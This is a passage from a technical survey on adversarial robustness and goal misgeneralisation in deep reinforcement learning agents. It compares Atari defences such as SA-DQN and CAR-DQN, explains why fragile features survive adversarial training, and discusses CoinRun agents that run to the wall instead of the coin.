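Repairing frames works when the change leaves the game's content intact. After a rotation, for example, the Pong ball is still in the same place relative to the paddles. Sun and colleagues therefore attacked with a diffusion model that generates realistic frames with different content, such as a ball in another place or an extra car on the road. One version of the attack keeps the frames close to what is really happening, while the other shows an imagined course of play that is consistent with what the agent has already observed.

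| Defence | Pong, close to true play | Pong, imagined play | Freeway, close to true play | Freeway, imagined play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard DQN) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

DP-DQN combines a diffusion model with belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning. In Pong, every defence failed, although DMBP saved a few points. In Freeway, the defences kept between a third and two thirds of the standard agent's undisturbed score, and SA-DQN did about as well as the methods that repair frames. DP-DQN had scored at least 28.5 points in Freeway under attacks limited to 15 grey levels, so resistance to norm-bounded changes was again a poor predictor of resistance to other kinds.

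These failures are weak evidence of non-robust features. An agent that moves its paddle towards a ball in the wrong place is using the right feature, and even an agent that read single frames perfectly would make the same mistake. In Freeway, some of the harm could instead come from faint patterns. In tests against DP-DQN, the generated frames that stayed close to true play had a perceptual distance of only 0.0008 from the real ones, less than half that of a one-level PGD perturbation. Faint patterns would also help explain why SA-DQN scored 19.4 while the standard agent scored 1.2.

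### When adversarial training helps

Work on classifiers suggests that the training radius makes a large difference. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary adversarial training could strongly reduce robustness to common corruptions, especially fog and contrast changes. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) found that it improved robustness if the radius was well chosen. Limiting perturbations by the perceptual distance Korkmaz uses, instead of a pixel norm, improved robustness further. Mouton and colleagues' medical classifiers also handled corrupted images much better after adversarial training. For training data with misleading correlations, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports a trade-off in general between adversarial robustness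 and robustness to distribution changes, but an improvement in the latter under certain conditions. The obvious experiment for Atari would be to train SA-DDQN at several radii and repeat Korkmaz's brightness tests on each policy.

Another option is to train on the natural changes themselves. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did this for robot policies that learn from demonstrations. Its method tracks which changes, such as blur, rotation, shifts and lighting, do the most harm, and trains the policy to act the same way under those. Average success over 17 kinds of disturbance rose by 12.6 percentage points for one type of policy and 10.4 for another, though some of the disturbances affected the robot's movements or instructions rather than its camera images. Viewpoint may be the hardest change to handle, since *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found current robot policies far more vulnerable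 to camera movement than to changes in lighting or background.

Lighting can still be a serious problem when someone chooses it to do harm. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) cut a simulated robot's success rate from 81.2% to zero with a well-placed coloured spotlight. Training on images with randomly altered colours restored it to 78.8%. But when a real robot had to pick up either a red or a blue ball as instructed, the policy trained this way succeeded at most 48.8% of the time under normal light, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 78.8% for the undefended policy. It had learned to withstand coloured light by largely ignoring colour. When Watanabe and colleagues varied properties such as brightness and saturation in training but not hue, the robot picked the right ball 95.0% of the time under normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight.

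## Why do non-robust features survive adversarial training?

Adversarially trained Atari policies still seem to depend on non-robust features, whereas Watanabe and colleagues' robot policy learned to ignore colour. Korkmaz's findings conflict on which features the Atari policies depend on. Korkmaz concluded from the 2022 transfer tests that adversarially trained policies have the same sensitive directions as standard ones, but from the 2021 and 2024 studies that adversarial training shifts the vulnerabilities to different features. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports both findings but doesn't discuss how to reconcile them.

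### Have the weak spots moved?

Both findings can be true, because a policy can have many sensitive directions. In the 2023 paper on natural changes, Korkmaz argues that such directions are abundant, since even changes made without knowledge of the policy fall along them. Suppose the average squared slope of the loss along three perpendicular directions, A, B and C, is as follows.

| Policy | A | B | C |
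|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| SA-DDQN | 1 | 4 | 5 |

RA-NLD, the 2024 method, returns only the steepest direction, which is A for the standard policy and C for the SA-DDQN policy. The two images would have nothing in common, so the weak spots would seem to have moved. But a perturbation computed in one random state of the standard policy might point along B, which could harm both policies, and the weak spots would then seem to be the same.

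The two tests also differ in how far they move from the original frame. RA-NLD measures the slope of the loss at the frame itself, while the transfer test moves a fixed distance away. In Pong, that distance is almost certainly larger than the one grey level that SA-DDQN trains for. The loss can be flat near a frame and steep further out.

The 2021 and 2022 results agree more closely than their conclusions do when compared game by game. In BankHeist, Korkmaz found in 2021 that the sensitive pixels barely moved, and in the 2022 test a direction from a standard policy harmed the SA-DDQN policy about as much as the standard one. In RoadRunner, the sensitive pixels did move, and the transferred direction harmed the SA-DDQN policy less than half as much as the standard one. Two games are too few to establish that a direction does less harm where the sensitive pixels move, and this pattern wouldn't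 explain why a direction from CrazyClimber did more harm in RoadRunner than RoadRunner's own direction.

To settle the question, one could measure how much of the adversarially trained policy's sensitivity lies along the standard policy's steepest directions. Let the columns of $V_k$ be the $k$ steepest directions of a standard policy, and let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ be the RA-NLD matrix of the adversarially trained policy on the same observations, with largest eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$. The shared fraction is

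$$\frac{\text{tr}\left(V_k^\top \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} V_k\right)}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_k}$$

For $k = 1$, this fraction is Korkmaz's feature correlation quotient, applied to two policies instead of two sets of observations from one policy. In the example, it is 1/5 = 0.2 for $k = 1$ and (1 + 4)/(5 + 4) ≈ 0.56 for $k = 2$, so the steepest direction alone would miss most of the overlap. The fraction needs to be compared with that of two standard policies trained from different random weights, because even two undisturbed runs of one Pong policy had a quotient of only 0.49. If the adversarially trained policy scored as high as the second standard policy, the directions would be shared, whereas a far lower score would mean that they had moved. Adding the directions to the observations, both within one grey level and beyond it, and measuring the return would show whether the overlap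 affects play.

### Fragility outside the training radius

The simplest explanation for why non-robust features survive is that training never penalised them. SA-DQN's penalty has no effect in a state where the preferred action's value stays far enough above the others under perturbations of one grey level, even if a perturbation of three would make the agent choose wrongly. The penalty also covers only neighbourhoods of states in the training batches, so it doesn't apply to a rotated frame, for example, which lies far from all of them.

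This fits most of the evidence from Atari. The transferred directions and the natural changes that defeated SA-DDQN policies were mostly larger than one grey level (1/255) per pixel. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, tested four methods, all trained at a radius of 1/255. In RoadRunner, none lost more than about 3% of its score under PGD at that radius. At 5/255, SA-DQN kept 7% of its undisturbed score, WocaR-DQN 15%, their own method CAR-DQN 32% and RADIAL 50%.

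In Pong, though, every method except SA-DQN still won nearly every point at 5/255, so the training radius doesn't determine where a policy will fail, even though training doesn't penalize features that break only under perturbations larger than that radius.

It also can't explain the changes of action that Korkmaz found in 2021 inside the radius. When Li and colleagues retested the published SA-DQN agent for RoadRunner, they could certify 81.9% of its steps, more than in the original tests. At the remaining steps, a permitted perturbation might change the action, even though the training penalised such changes.

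### Small on average, large nearby

Another explanation is how Q-learning measures its errors. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), Li, Zhang and colleagues argued that standard training keeps the average error small, which isn't enough for robustness. They extended the argument in February 2025.

Suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1, and waiting is worth 1 more than moving up in every state. A network has learned the right values except in 1,000 evenly spaced strips, each 0.00001 wide, where it overestimates "up" by 1.2. The strips cover 1% of the states, so the average error for "up" is only 0.012 and the agent acts wrongly 1% of the time. But neighbouring strips are 0.001 apart, so an adversary that can shift the observation by 0.0005 can move it into a strip from any state and cause a mistake. If no single error exceeded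 0.4, the network would rank the actions correctly everywhere, and the adversary could not cause any mistakes.

In general, one can measure the error by

$$\|Q - Q^*\|_p = \left(\int |Q - Q^*|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, this measure adds up the errors, so a large error in a tiny region hardly counts. Large errors count for more as $p$ grows, and $p = \infty$ gives the largest error anywhere. Li and colleagues prove that there is a task in which, for any finite $p$, the error can be arbitrarily small while nearly every state has a harmful perturbation within the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. If the error is small for $p = \infty$, the vulnerable states in that task cover only about $2\epsilon$ of the line, close to the point where the optimal action changes.

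A learner doesn't know $Q^*$, so it can only check how far its estimates are from satisfying the Bellman equation. If the maximum mismatch over all states and actions is at most $\delta$, every Q-value is within $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of the truth, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is $100\delta$, so the mismatch has to be very small before the bound is much help in identifying the best action.

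The argument assumes that the adversary can't change which action is truly best. If it can't, the policy that is best without an adversary is also best against the strongest one, and robustness doesn't have to reduce reward. The assumption excludes cases like Zhang and colleagues' three-state example. Li and colleagues show that it can fail only within $\epsilon$ of a tie between actions or a sudden jump in the true Q-values, and argue that such states are rare. For continuous tasks, that seems too optimistic. If Q-values vary smoothly and the best action differs between two states, there must be a tie somewhere between them. But a mistake near a tie loses little reward, so the serious exceptions are the jumps. For Atari with perturbations of one grey level, the assumption looks reasonable, since a change that small can't hide the ball.

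*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) argues that it is often impractical to guarantee the same action in all neighbouring states, and that the performance of methods that attempt this drops a great deal when an attack succeeds.

CAR-DQN is the method that Li and colleagues built on their theory. For each stored step $i$, it looks for the observation within the radius where the Q-value of the action taken is furthest from its target, and minimises

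$$\sum_i \alpha_i \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s_i)} \left| r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s'_i, a') - Q(\hat{s}, a_i) \right|$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is the slowly updated copy of the network that supplies the targets. The weights $\alpha_i$ grow exponentially with the error. For example, if three steps have worst-case errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, the third gets 79% of the weight. This weighting approximates the maximum but still includes the rest of the batch.

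The table shows scores under PGD at 1/255 for agents trained to minimise different errors.

| Error minimised in training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error ($p = 1$) | −21.0 | 0.0 | 27 | 0 |
| Root mean square error ($p = 2$) | −21.0 | 21.7 | 19 | 0 |
| Worst-case errors, plain average over the batch | 20.7 | 30.9 | 1,316 | 36,760 |
| Worst-case errors, larger ones weighted more (CAR-DQN) | 21.0 | 33.2 | 1,357 | 48,230 |
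| Only the largest worst-case error in the batch | 21.0 | 31.5 | 1,289 | 24,540 |

Li and colleagues take the contrast between CAR-DQN and the first two rows as support for their theory, but the third row also uses an average, and those agents kept most of the robustness. The bottom row comes closest to a true maximum, yet its agents did much worse in RoadRunner. Searching for bad observations around each state seems to matter most, and SA-DQN already does that. The theory therefore explains the fragility of standard policies better than the fragility that remains after adversarial training. It also shows only that a policy with a small average error *can* be fragile everywhere, not that trained networks have errors of this shape.

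CAR-DQN's results suggest that the form of the loss matters. When both methods used PGD to search for perturbations, CAR-DQN scored 43,286 under attack in RoadRunner, compared with 20,482 for SA-DQN. SA-DQN measures the ordinary error on clean observations and adds a penalty for action changes, while CAR-DQN trains the values to be accurate on perturbed observations.

### When a fragile feature is worth its penalty

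A separate penalty creates a trade-off, because a fragile feature can survive training if it improves the fit to the rewards enough to outweigh the penalty. Suppose a fragile feature lowers the average Q-learning loss by 0.002 and raises the average penalty by 0.1. With a penalty weight of 0.01, which is within SA-DQN's usual range, the higher penalty adds only 0.001 to the total loss, so the total is lower with the feature than without it.

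Whether a policy must give up reward to become robust is a separate question. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares standard training with training that directly maximises the return under the strongest adversary. The experiments used PPO on simulated walking robots and tested each agent with six attacks. The table gives the mean return without an attack and under the most damaging one.

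| Task | Standard, no attack | Standard, worst attack | Robust, no attack | Robust, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Robust training lowered the undisturbed return by 32% to 72%. The December 2025 paper attributes this loss to training that stalls short of the best policy, rather than to a robust policy having to give up the reward that fragile features provide. It assumes that the adversary can't change the best action, which means standard and robust training have the same best policy. In practice, neither finds it. The paper proves that robust training approaches a *first-order stationary policy*, where the gradient is zero and training stalls. Earlier work had shown the same for standard training.

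The two kinds of training stall at different policies because the adversary changes the return landscape. The return under attack is never higher than the ordinary return, and it is only slightly lower for a robust policy but far lower for a fragile one. Fragile policies therefore become valleys, which can separate a mediocre robust policy from a much better one. In a task with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended up at a robust policy with a low return. Li and colleagues also construct a task in which removing a single policy splits the set of robust policies into disconnected pieces, so gradient steps that stay among robust policies can hardly cross from one piece to another.

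If this account is right, a less destructive adversary should improve the return both with and without an attack. BARPO, their alternative, uses an adversary that changes the agent's action probabilities as much as it can instead of minimising the return. The basic form of BARPO raised the undisturbed return by 75% in Hopper, 104% in Walker2d, 156% in HalfCheetah and 113% in Ant. It also raised the return under the worst attack, by 4% (Hopper) to 209% (HalfCheetah). Much of the reward loss was evidently unnecessary for robustness, since there was a policy with a higher return that was at least as robust.

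The earlier work on infinity error suggests the same. CAR-PPO, the PPO version of that method, matched or beat standard PPO without an attack in three of these tasks and scored 7% lower in Ant. Its return under the worst attack was 31% to 304% higher than the best competing method's. In RoadRunner, CAR-DQN scored 49,398 without an attack, compared with 41,492 for a standard DQN. However, CAR-DQN started from the standard agent's weights and trained for another 4.5 million steps.

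These results make it hard to argue that fragile features are indispensable in these tasks at these radii, but they don't show that SA-DQN's penalty is large enough to remove them. Li and colleagues' robust objective has no penalty weight, their robots have at most 111 inputs, and they measured returns rather than features. Training SA-DDQN with several penalty weights would test this directly. If fragile features survive because their benefit outweighs the penalty, a larger weight should remove more of them, and the undisturbed score should fall if the removed features were useful.

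### Learning from its own play

In Q-learning, unlike in image classification, the training data depend on what the network has learned, because the policy determines which states enter the memory and the network's own estimates supply the targets. SA-DQN's penalty adds to this dependence by training the network to keep its currently preferred action when the input is perturbed. Suppose a fragile pattern leads a Pong agent to prefer "up" by mistake. The penalty trains the agent to prefer "up" on perturbed frames as well, and the memory comes to hold mostly the results of moving up and little evidence about the alternatives.

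The agent can have very little evidence about the value of alternative actions. By the end of CAR-DQN's training, the agent acted at random on only 1% of steps. At that rate, in a game with 18 actions, random choice produces any particular action about once in 1,800 steps. But an SA-DQN penalty can lower the value of the strongest alternative every time a vulnerable state appears in a batch, whether or not the agent has recently tried that action.

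One would therefore expect adversarially trained policies to misjudge the actions they rarely take. In *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function for Non-Optimal Actions*, Korkmaz (2021) found that adversarially trained policies in Atari games estimated the values of non-optimal actions less accurately than standard policies did. Korkmaz's later linear example, in which a penalty of this kind favours the wrong order among inferior actions, may explain why.

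Such errors could make the remaining fragility more harmful. Suppose moving up is really worth 2.0, waiting 1.9 and moving down 0.2, but the network estimates waiting at 1.0 and moving down at 1.2. Without a perturbation, the agent still moves up, so the errors don't matter. But if a perturbation lowers only the estimate for moving up, and lowers it below 1.2, the agent moves down and loses 1.8. With accurate values for the other two actions, it would have waited and lost only 0.1. This might contribute to the sudden collapse of some SA-DQN policies outside their training radius, though nobody seems to have tested the connection.

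Still, a wrong value for an unused action isn't a non-robust feature, and a policy can be very robust despite many such errors. Fragile features can also survive adversarial training without self-generated data. Crawford and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers on fixed images and labels, and an attack with a large enough radius could still alter their features. CAR-DQN learns from its own play and its own estimates, yet it loses almost no performance to attacks at 1/255. The feedback loop is better seen as something that can worsen the remaining fragility than as its main cause.

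### No robust cue to replace it

Non-robust features may survive adversarial training because of the environment. If only a faint pattern indicates which action will earn a reward, every policy that scores well has to use that pattern, and no training method can remove the dependence without lowering the score. Korkmaz favours an explanation of this kind, and concludes from the 2022 transfer tests that sensitive directions are "a part of the learning environment". But the policies in those tests shared much of their training procedure, so the tests alone can't establish this.

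A lack of robust cues is unlikely to explain why non-robust features survive in the four Atari games used in most of these experiments, when perturbations are limited to one grey level per pixel. Several methods reach nearly full scores under PGD attacks of that size, so the screen must contain enough robust information to play well. This is obvious in Pong, where the ball is far brighter than the background. A lack of robust cues is a more plausible explanation when perturbations are larger or the important objects are small or faint.

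### Which explanations compete?

Elimadi's toy network dropped its weak features cleanly, but the setup excluded most of the reasons such features might survive. The adversary could disrupt every weak feature, dropping them had almost no effect on performance, and the inputs and targets didn't depend on what the network had learned. An Atari policy may respond to patterns that break only at perturbations of three grey levels, or that help it score, and its actions affect its later inputs. There is therefore no reason to expect adversarial training to remove its non-robust features as cleanly.

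The limited training radius explains fragility to perturbations that training didn't cover, so it is compatible with all the other explanations. It is also the best supported explanation for Atari, because scores in RoadRunner fall steeply once perturbations exceed 1/255. The other explanations are needed mainly for the fragility that remains inside the radius.

The main disagreement is about whether the best policy is robust. If the infinity-error argument is right, it is, and any remaining fragility is a failure of training. But if fragile features earn reward that no robust feature could, the best policy must be partly fragile. This requires an environment that lacks an equally useful robust cue, so the strong form of the reward explanation depends on the environmental one. CAR-DQN's results favour the infinity-error argument in the four Atari games for perturbations of one grey level.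 They don't show whether the best policy is robust to perturbations large enough to hide something the agent needs to see.

The infinity-error argument is compatible with a weaker form of the reward explanation, in which a small penalty weight lets training keep non-robust features it could have replaced. It is also compatible with the explanation based on feedback from the agent's own play, since large errors could persist in rarely visited states and for rarely tried actions without raising the average error much.

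The explanations also lead to different expectations about which sensitive directions survive. If the environment forces policies to use a fragile cue, standard and adversarially trained policies should share sensitive directions, regardless of their initial random weights. If the agent's early choices matter most, the directions should vary from run to run. If the training radius is the main limit, many of the old directions should remain but require larger perturbations to do harm, and training at a larger radius should further increase the size required.

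## How can a training environment teach a fragile cue?

A policy can learn to depend on a fragile cue even when the screen also shows a robust one. This can happen when the two cues always appear together in training, because following either one earns the same reward. The clearest experiments use CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin at the far right.

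### Two policies with the same reward

Compare a policy that goes to the coin with one that simply goes right, and suppose that both are skilled enough to survive.

| Position of the coin | "Go to the coin" earns | "Go right" earns |
|---|---|---|
| At the right-hand wall | 1 | 1 |
| Somewhere else | 1 | 1 if it happens to run into the coin, otherwise 0 |

If the coin is at the right-hand wall in every training level, no amount of training data can distinguish a policy that goes to the coin from one that just goes right. Moving the coin in a few levels creates only a small difference in average reward. Suppose the coin is worth a reward of 1 and is moved in 2% of levels. If the policy that goes right still runs into the moved coin half the time, its average reward falls by only 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

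The reward doesn't determine which cue the agent learns, but the size of each cue can. Suppose a network estimates the coming reward as a weighted sum of pixels, with all weights starting at zero. Just before the agent scores, the coin fills 25 pixels and the wall 225, all with value 1. At other times neither is in view. Each step of gradient descent adds the same amount to all 250 weights, until each reaches 1/250 and the sum is 1. The wall then contributes 0.9 of the estimate and the coin 0.1, only because the wall is bigger. If the coin is moved elsewhere, the network still estimates a reward of 0.9 when only the wall is in view.

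A faint pattern can gain influence in the same way. Replace the wall with a pattern of strength 0.05 spread over all 7,056 pixels of an 84 × 84 frame. Each weight now grows in proportion to its pixel's value, so a cue's contribution depends on the sum of its squared pixel values:

$$\frac{7{,}056 \times 0.05^2}{7{,}056 \times 0.05^2 + 25 \times 1^2} \approx 0.41$$

An adversary could cancel this 41% of the estimate by changing every pixel by 0.05. The same change to the coin's pixels would lower the coin's contribution by only a twentieth. The network would have learned a fragile cue even though a robust one predicted the reward just as well.

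### What CoinRun agents pursue

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on 100,000 CoinRun levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers now call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but behaves as if it had a different goal. "Goal" here means whatever description best predicts the behaviour, and Koch and colleagues don't assume that the network represents a goal explicitly.

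How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it seeks the coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A blind policy that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The difference is too large to be chance, but the researchers plausibly attribute it to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

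Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. The more often it moved, the less often agents skipped it and ran to the end. Moving it in 2% of levels cut these failures to roughly a third, even though following the coin instead of the wall would then raise the average reward by only about 1%. One likely reason is that following the coin earns more than following the wall in levels where the coin has moved, and never earns less. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level also found coins anywhere else in it.

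The share of training levels that must separate the cue from the goal varies between tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. When the cheese was usually in the top left corner, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In another task the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of levels was enough to teach the mouse to go to the cheese.

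They also prove that a small share of levels that separate the two goals may not be enough. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. If at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the levels separates the goals, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still meet this condition. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a policy. In the corner maze, a 1% share was enough when training concentrated on the levels where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible return. The network could therefore learn the right goal from rare examples, but ordinary training gave them too little weight.

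Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without any new reward. Their algorithm used images from 50 levels with moved coins to generate two possible goals, and a person chose the right one. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. The algorithm is proprietary to the company where some of the researchers work, so others can't easily check the result.

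### Scenery that varies with the level

An agent can also learn from parts of the picture that have nothing to do with the task. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this problem by keeping a game's rules and rewards fixed and changing only what the agent sees. In level $\theta$, the agent receives the observation

$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

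where $s$ is the true state of the game. The function $f$ draws what looks the same in every level, such as the player's character and its enemies. The function $g_\theta$ draws scenery that differs between levels, and $h$ combines the two. Because the scenery also depends on $s$, it can reveal the state within a level as well as the objects do. In the next level, however, the same scenery means something else. *Observational overfitting* means learning to rely on $g_\theta$. Its cost is the *generalisation gap*, the average return on the training levels minus the average over all levels.

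A linear version shows why training doesn't prevent this. Let the agent see two sets of numbers, $o_1 = W_c\, s$, which is the same function of the state in every level, and $o_2 = W_\theta\, s$, which is not. The matrices preserve all the information in $s$, so that $W_c^\top W_c = W_\theta^\top W_\theta = I$. If the best action is $Ps$, then in a single training level the policy

$$a = \lambda\, P W_c^\top o_1 + (1-\lambda)\, P W_\theta^\top o_2$$

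gives exactly $Ps$ for every value of $\lambda$. Only $\lambda = 1$ also works in other levels. In a one-step version of this problem, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from random weights can't remove the scenery component, so a gap always remains. In their experiments on the full version, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of scenery inputs.

They found a natural example in the game Sonic the Hedgehog. The agent trained on 47 levels and earned reward for moving right. Heat maps showed that it was sensitive to the timer and to background objects such as clouds, both of which change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the full training target of 5,000 points. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average score on 11 unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another.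 The standard deviation between runs was 40. These gains are real but modest, so the scoreboard probably explains only part of the difficulty with new levels.

*Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar experiment in Pong. The researchers made the game fully predictable, ended it after the first point and added a progress bar that counted frames. An agent could then play perfectly by learning which move to make at each moment. One agent saw only the bar, and another saw only the playing field. Both achieved nearly the best possible training return, so a near-perfect score was not evidence that an agent could see the ball.

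To rule out reliance on scenery, one would have to check that a policy chooses the same action when the same situation looks different. But a learner has no information about which frames from different levels show the same situation, as Xie and Zhang (2025) note in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They work around this by training two agents on the same frames. Each agent's network encodes a frame differently, and each agent learns to keep its own policy stable under that difference while disrupting the other's. They report clear improvements on ProcGen games, especially at the harder setting. This is adversarial training against differences between internal encodings rather than small changes to pixels.

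### The other paddle in Pong

Ordinary Pong also has two cues that almost always go together, the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle, because the computer opponent keeps its paddle level with the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights over 100,000 frames of random play. A DQN agent that thoroughly beat the opponent in the normal game couldn't return the ball once the researchers made the opponent invisible.

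Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test, because a good player might watch the opponent for other reasons, for example to aim the ball past it. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports that performance also dropped when the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving while the ball approached the agent. This is better evidence that agents use the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) finds the same kind of dependence with every algorithm tested, and reports that agents fail even when a change makes a game easier.

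The Pong results in earlier sections may therefore come from policies that partly track the wrong object. But the opponent's paddle is a large, bright shape, and changing each pixel by one grey level can't hide or move it.

### Spurious, non-robust or the wrong goal

People often confuse three failings. A cue is *spurious* if it is useful in training but not elsewhere, and *non-robust* if a tiny, well-chosen change to the input can reverse what it indicates. An agent has learned the *wrong goal* if it competently pursues something other than what its designers rewarded.

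| Case | Spurious | Non-robust | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball in Pong | Yes | No | No |
| The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues isolated in photographs | No | Yes | No |
| Collecting too many keys | No | No | Yes |
| Running to the wall in CoinRun | Yes | No | Yes |
| A Pong frame counter only one grey level brighter than its background (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | No |

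The photographic patterns aren't spurious in this sense, because networks that learned only from them still classified new photographs well above chance. The keys come from a maze game that Koch and colleagues adapted, in which an agent needs a key to open each chest but earns reward only for the chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent had a use for every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key. It recognised the keys correctly, and they were useful up to a point, but it acted as if they were valuable in themselves.

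The table describes the cues but not how a network detects them. A network might recognise a large paddle by a fragile fragment of its outline, as Springer and colleagues suggested for objects in photographs. An attack could then exploit that fragment.

Each failing needs a different remedy. SA-DQN's penalty covers changes of one grey level, so it does not discourage a policy from relying on the opponent's paddle or running to the wall. Moving the coin around separates it from the wall, but does not stop a small perturbation from disrupting the network's detection of the coin.

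### Do the environments cause the shared weaknesses?

Some sensitive directions harm policies in several games, and Korkmaz concluded from this that these directions belong to the training environments and don't depend on the algorithm or the network design. This is plausible, because environments can teach bad cues, and Stevinson and colleagues found that correlations in the training data can make separately trained classifiers vulnerable to the same attacks.

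However, Korkmaz's policies had much more in common than their environments. They all used double Q-learning or its adversarially trained version, mostly with the same priority scheme for replaying stored steps. The comparison of network designs in Pong covered only variants of double Q-learning. Atari agents of this type also usually receive frames in the same 84 × 84 greyscale format.

Shared directions could have several causes. A perturbation of the shrunken grey frame may be unlike anything the games display, so training would hardly constrain the response to it, and networks of the same design may respond alike. The first layer of a standard DQN moves its filters across the frame four pixels at a time, which could make it sensitive to patterns with that spacing in any game. The regular grid of sensitive pixels that Korkmaz found in Freeway in 2021 might be an example. Errors in the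 Q-values of rarely tried actions could also make different policies fragile in similar ways.

The transfer between games arguably supports these explanations better than Korkmaz's. In three of the six games, a direction from another game did at least about as much harm as the game's own. Pong and CrazyClimber share almost no rules or objects, but their policies share a training procedure and the graphics of the same 1970s console. Korkmaz could still be right if "environment" includes the console's graphics, but then the cause would not be what each game rewards.

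Other experiments suggest that the cues a policy learns depend on the network's design as well as the environment. Song and colleagues trained three designs on the same task and scenery-only observations, so the networks could succeed only by using the scenery to memorise each level. NatureCNN, a DQN-style design, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. A deeper design called IMPALA could memorise two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA couldn't memorise even two.

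An agent's earlier training also affects which features it comes to value. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that trained on one goal and then on another, where each goal had two features (shape, for example). If the second goal shared a feature with the first, the agents came to value the second goal's other feature much less than if both had been new. So two agents can finish training on the same goal but prefer different features of it.

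A controlled experiment could separate the possible causes. Researchers would train policies on two games, each drawn in two styles with the same rules, using two kinds of preprocessing, two network designs and two learning algorithms. Five random starts for each of the 2⁵ = 32 combinations would give 160 policies. The researchers would need to apply perturbations to the original colour screen, so that the same perturbation could pass through either kind of preprocessing. For each pair of policies, they would compare the harm from a perturbation transferred from one to the other with the harm from the same pixel changes in shuffled positions.

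| What the two policies share | Expected if the game causes the directions | Expected if the training procedure does |
|---|---|---|
| Only the game and its drawing style | High transfer | Low transfer |
| Everything except the game | Low transfer | High transfer |
| Everything except the drawing style | High if the rules matter, low if the picture does | High transfer |

Two further controls would help. The first is to compute directions on an untrained network with random weights. If these also harmed trained policies, learning from the game could not be the cause of the harm. The second is to train networks on normal game frames with the rewards shuffled. If their directions did as much harm as those from normal policies, the harm would depend on the pictures and not on how useful the patterns are for earning reward.

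The most direct test would be to plant a fragile cue. In half the training runs, a pattern one grey level strong would indicate the best action, and in the other half it would vary at random. If the policies had learned to use the pattern, reversing it after training should ruin only the first group's scores. The experiments by Song and colleagues and the Pong study with the progress bar come closest, since both change the observation and keep the task fixed, but the cues they add are much more visible. Even if policies learned the planted cue, this would show only that an environment *can* teach a non-robust feature. Finding out whether the original Atari games do would still require the comparison across games and training procedures.

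## Does varying the training environment change what is learned?

Moving the coin in a small share of CoinRun levels changed which cue the agents followed. More variety in training should break other misleading correlations too, and it helps agents handle unfamiliar situations. It is much less certain that variety makes them harder to attack, because researchers who varied the environment mostly measured success on new levels.

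### New levels in every episode

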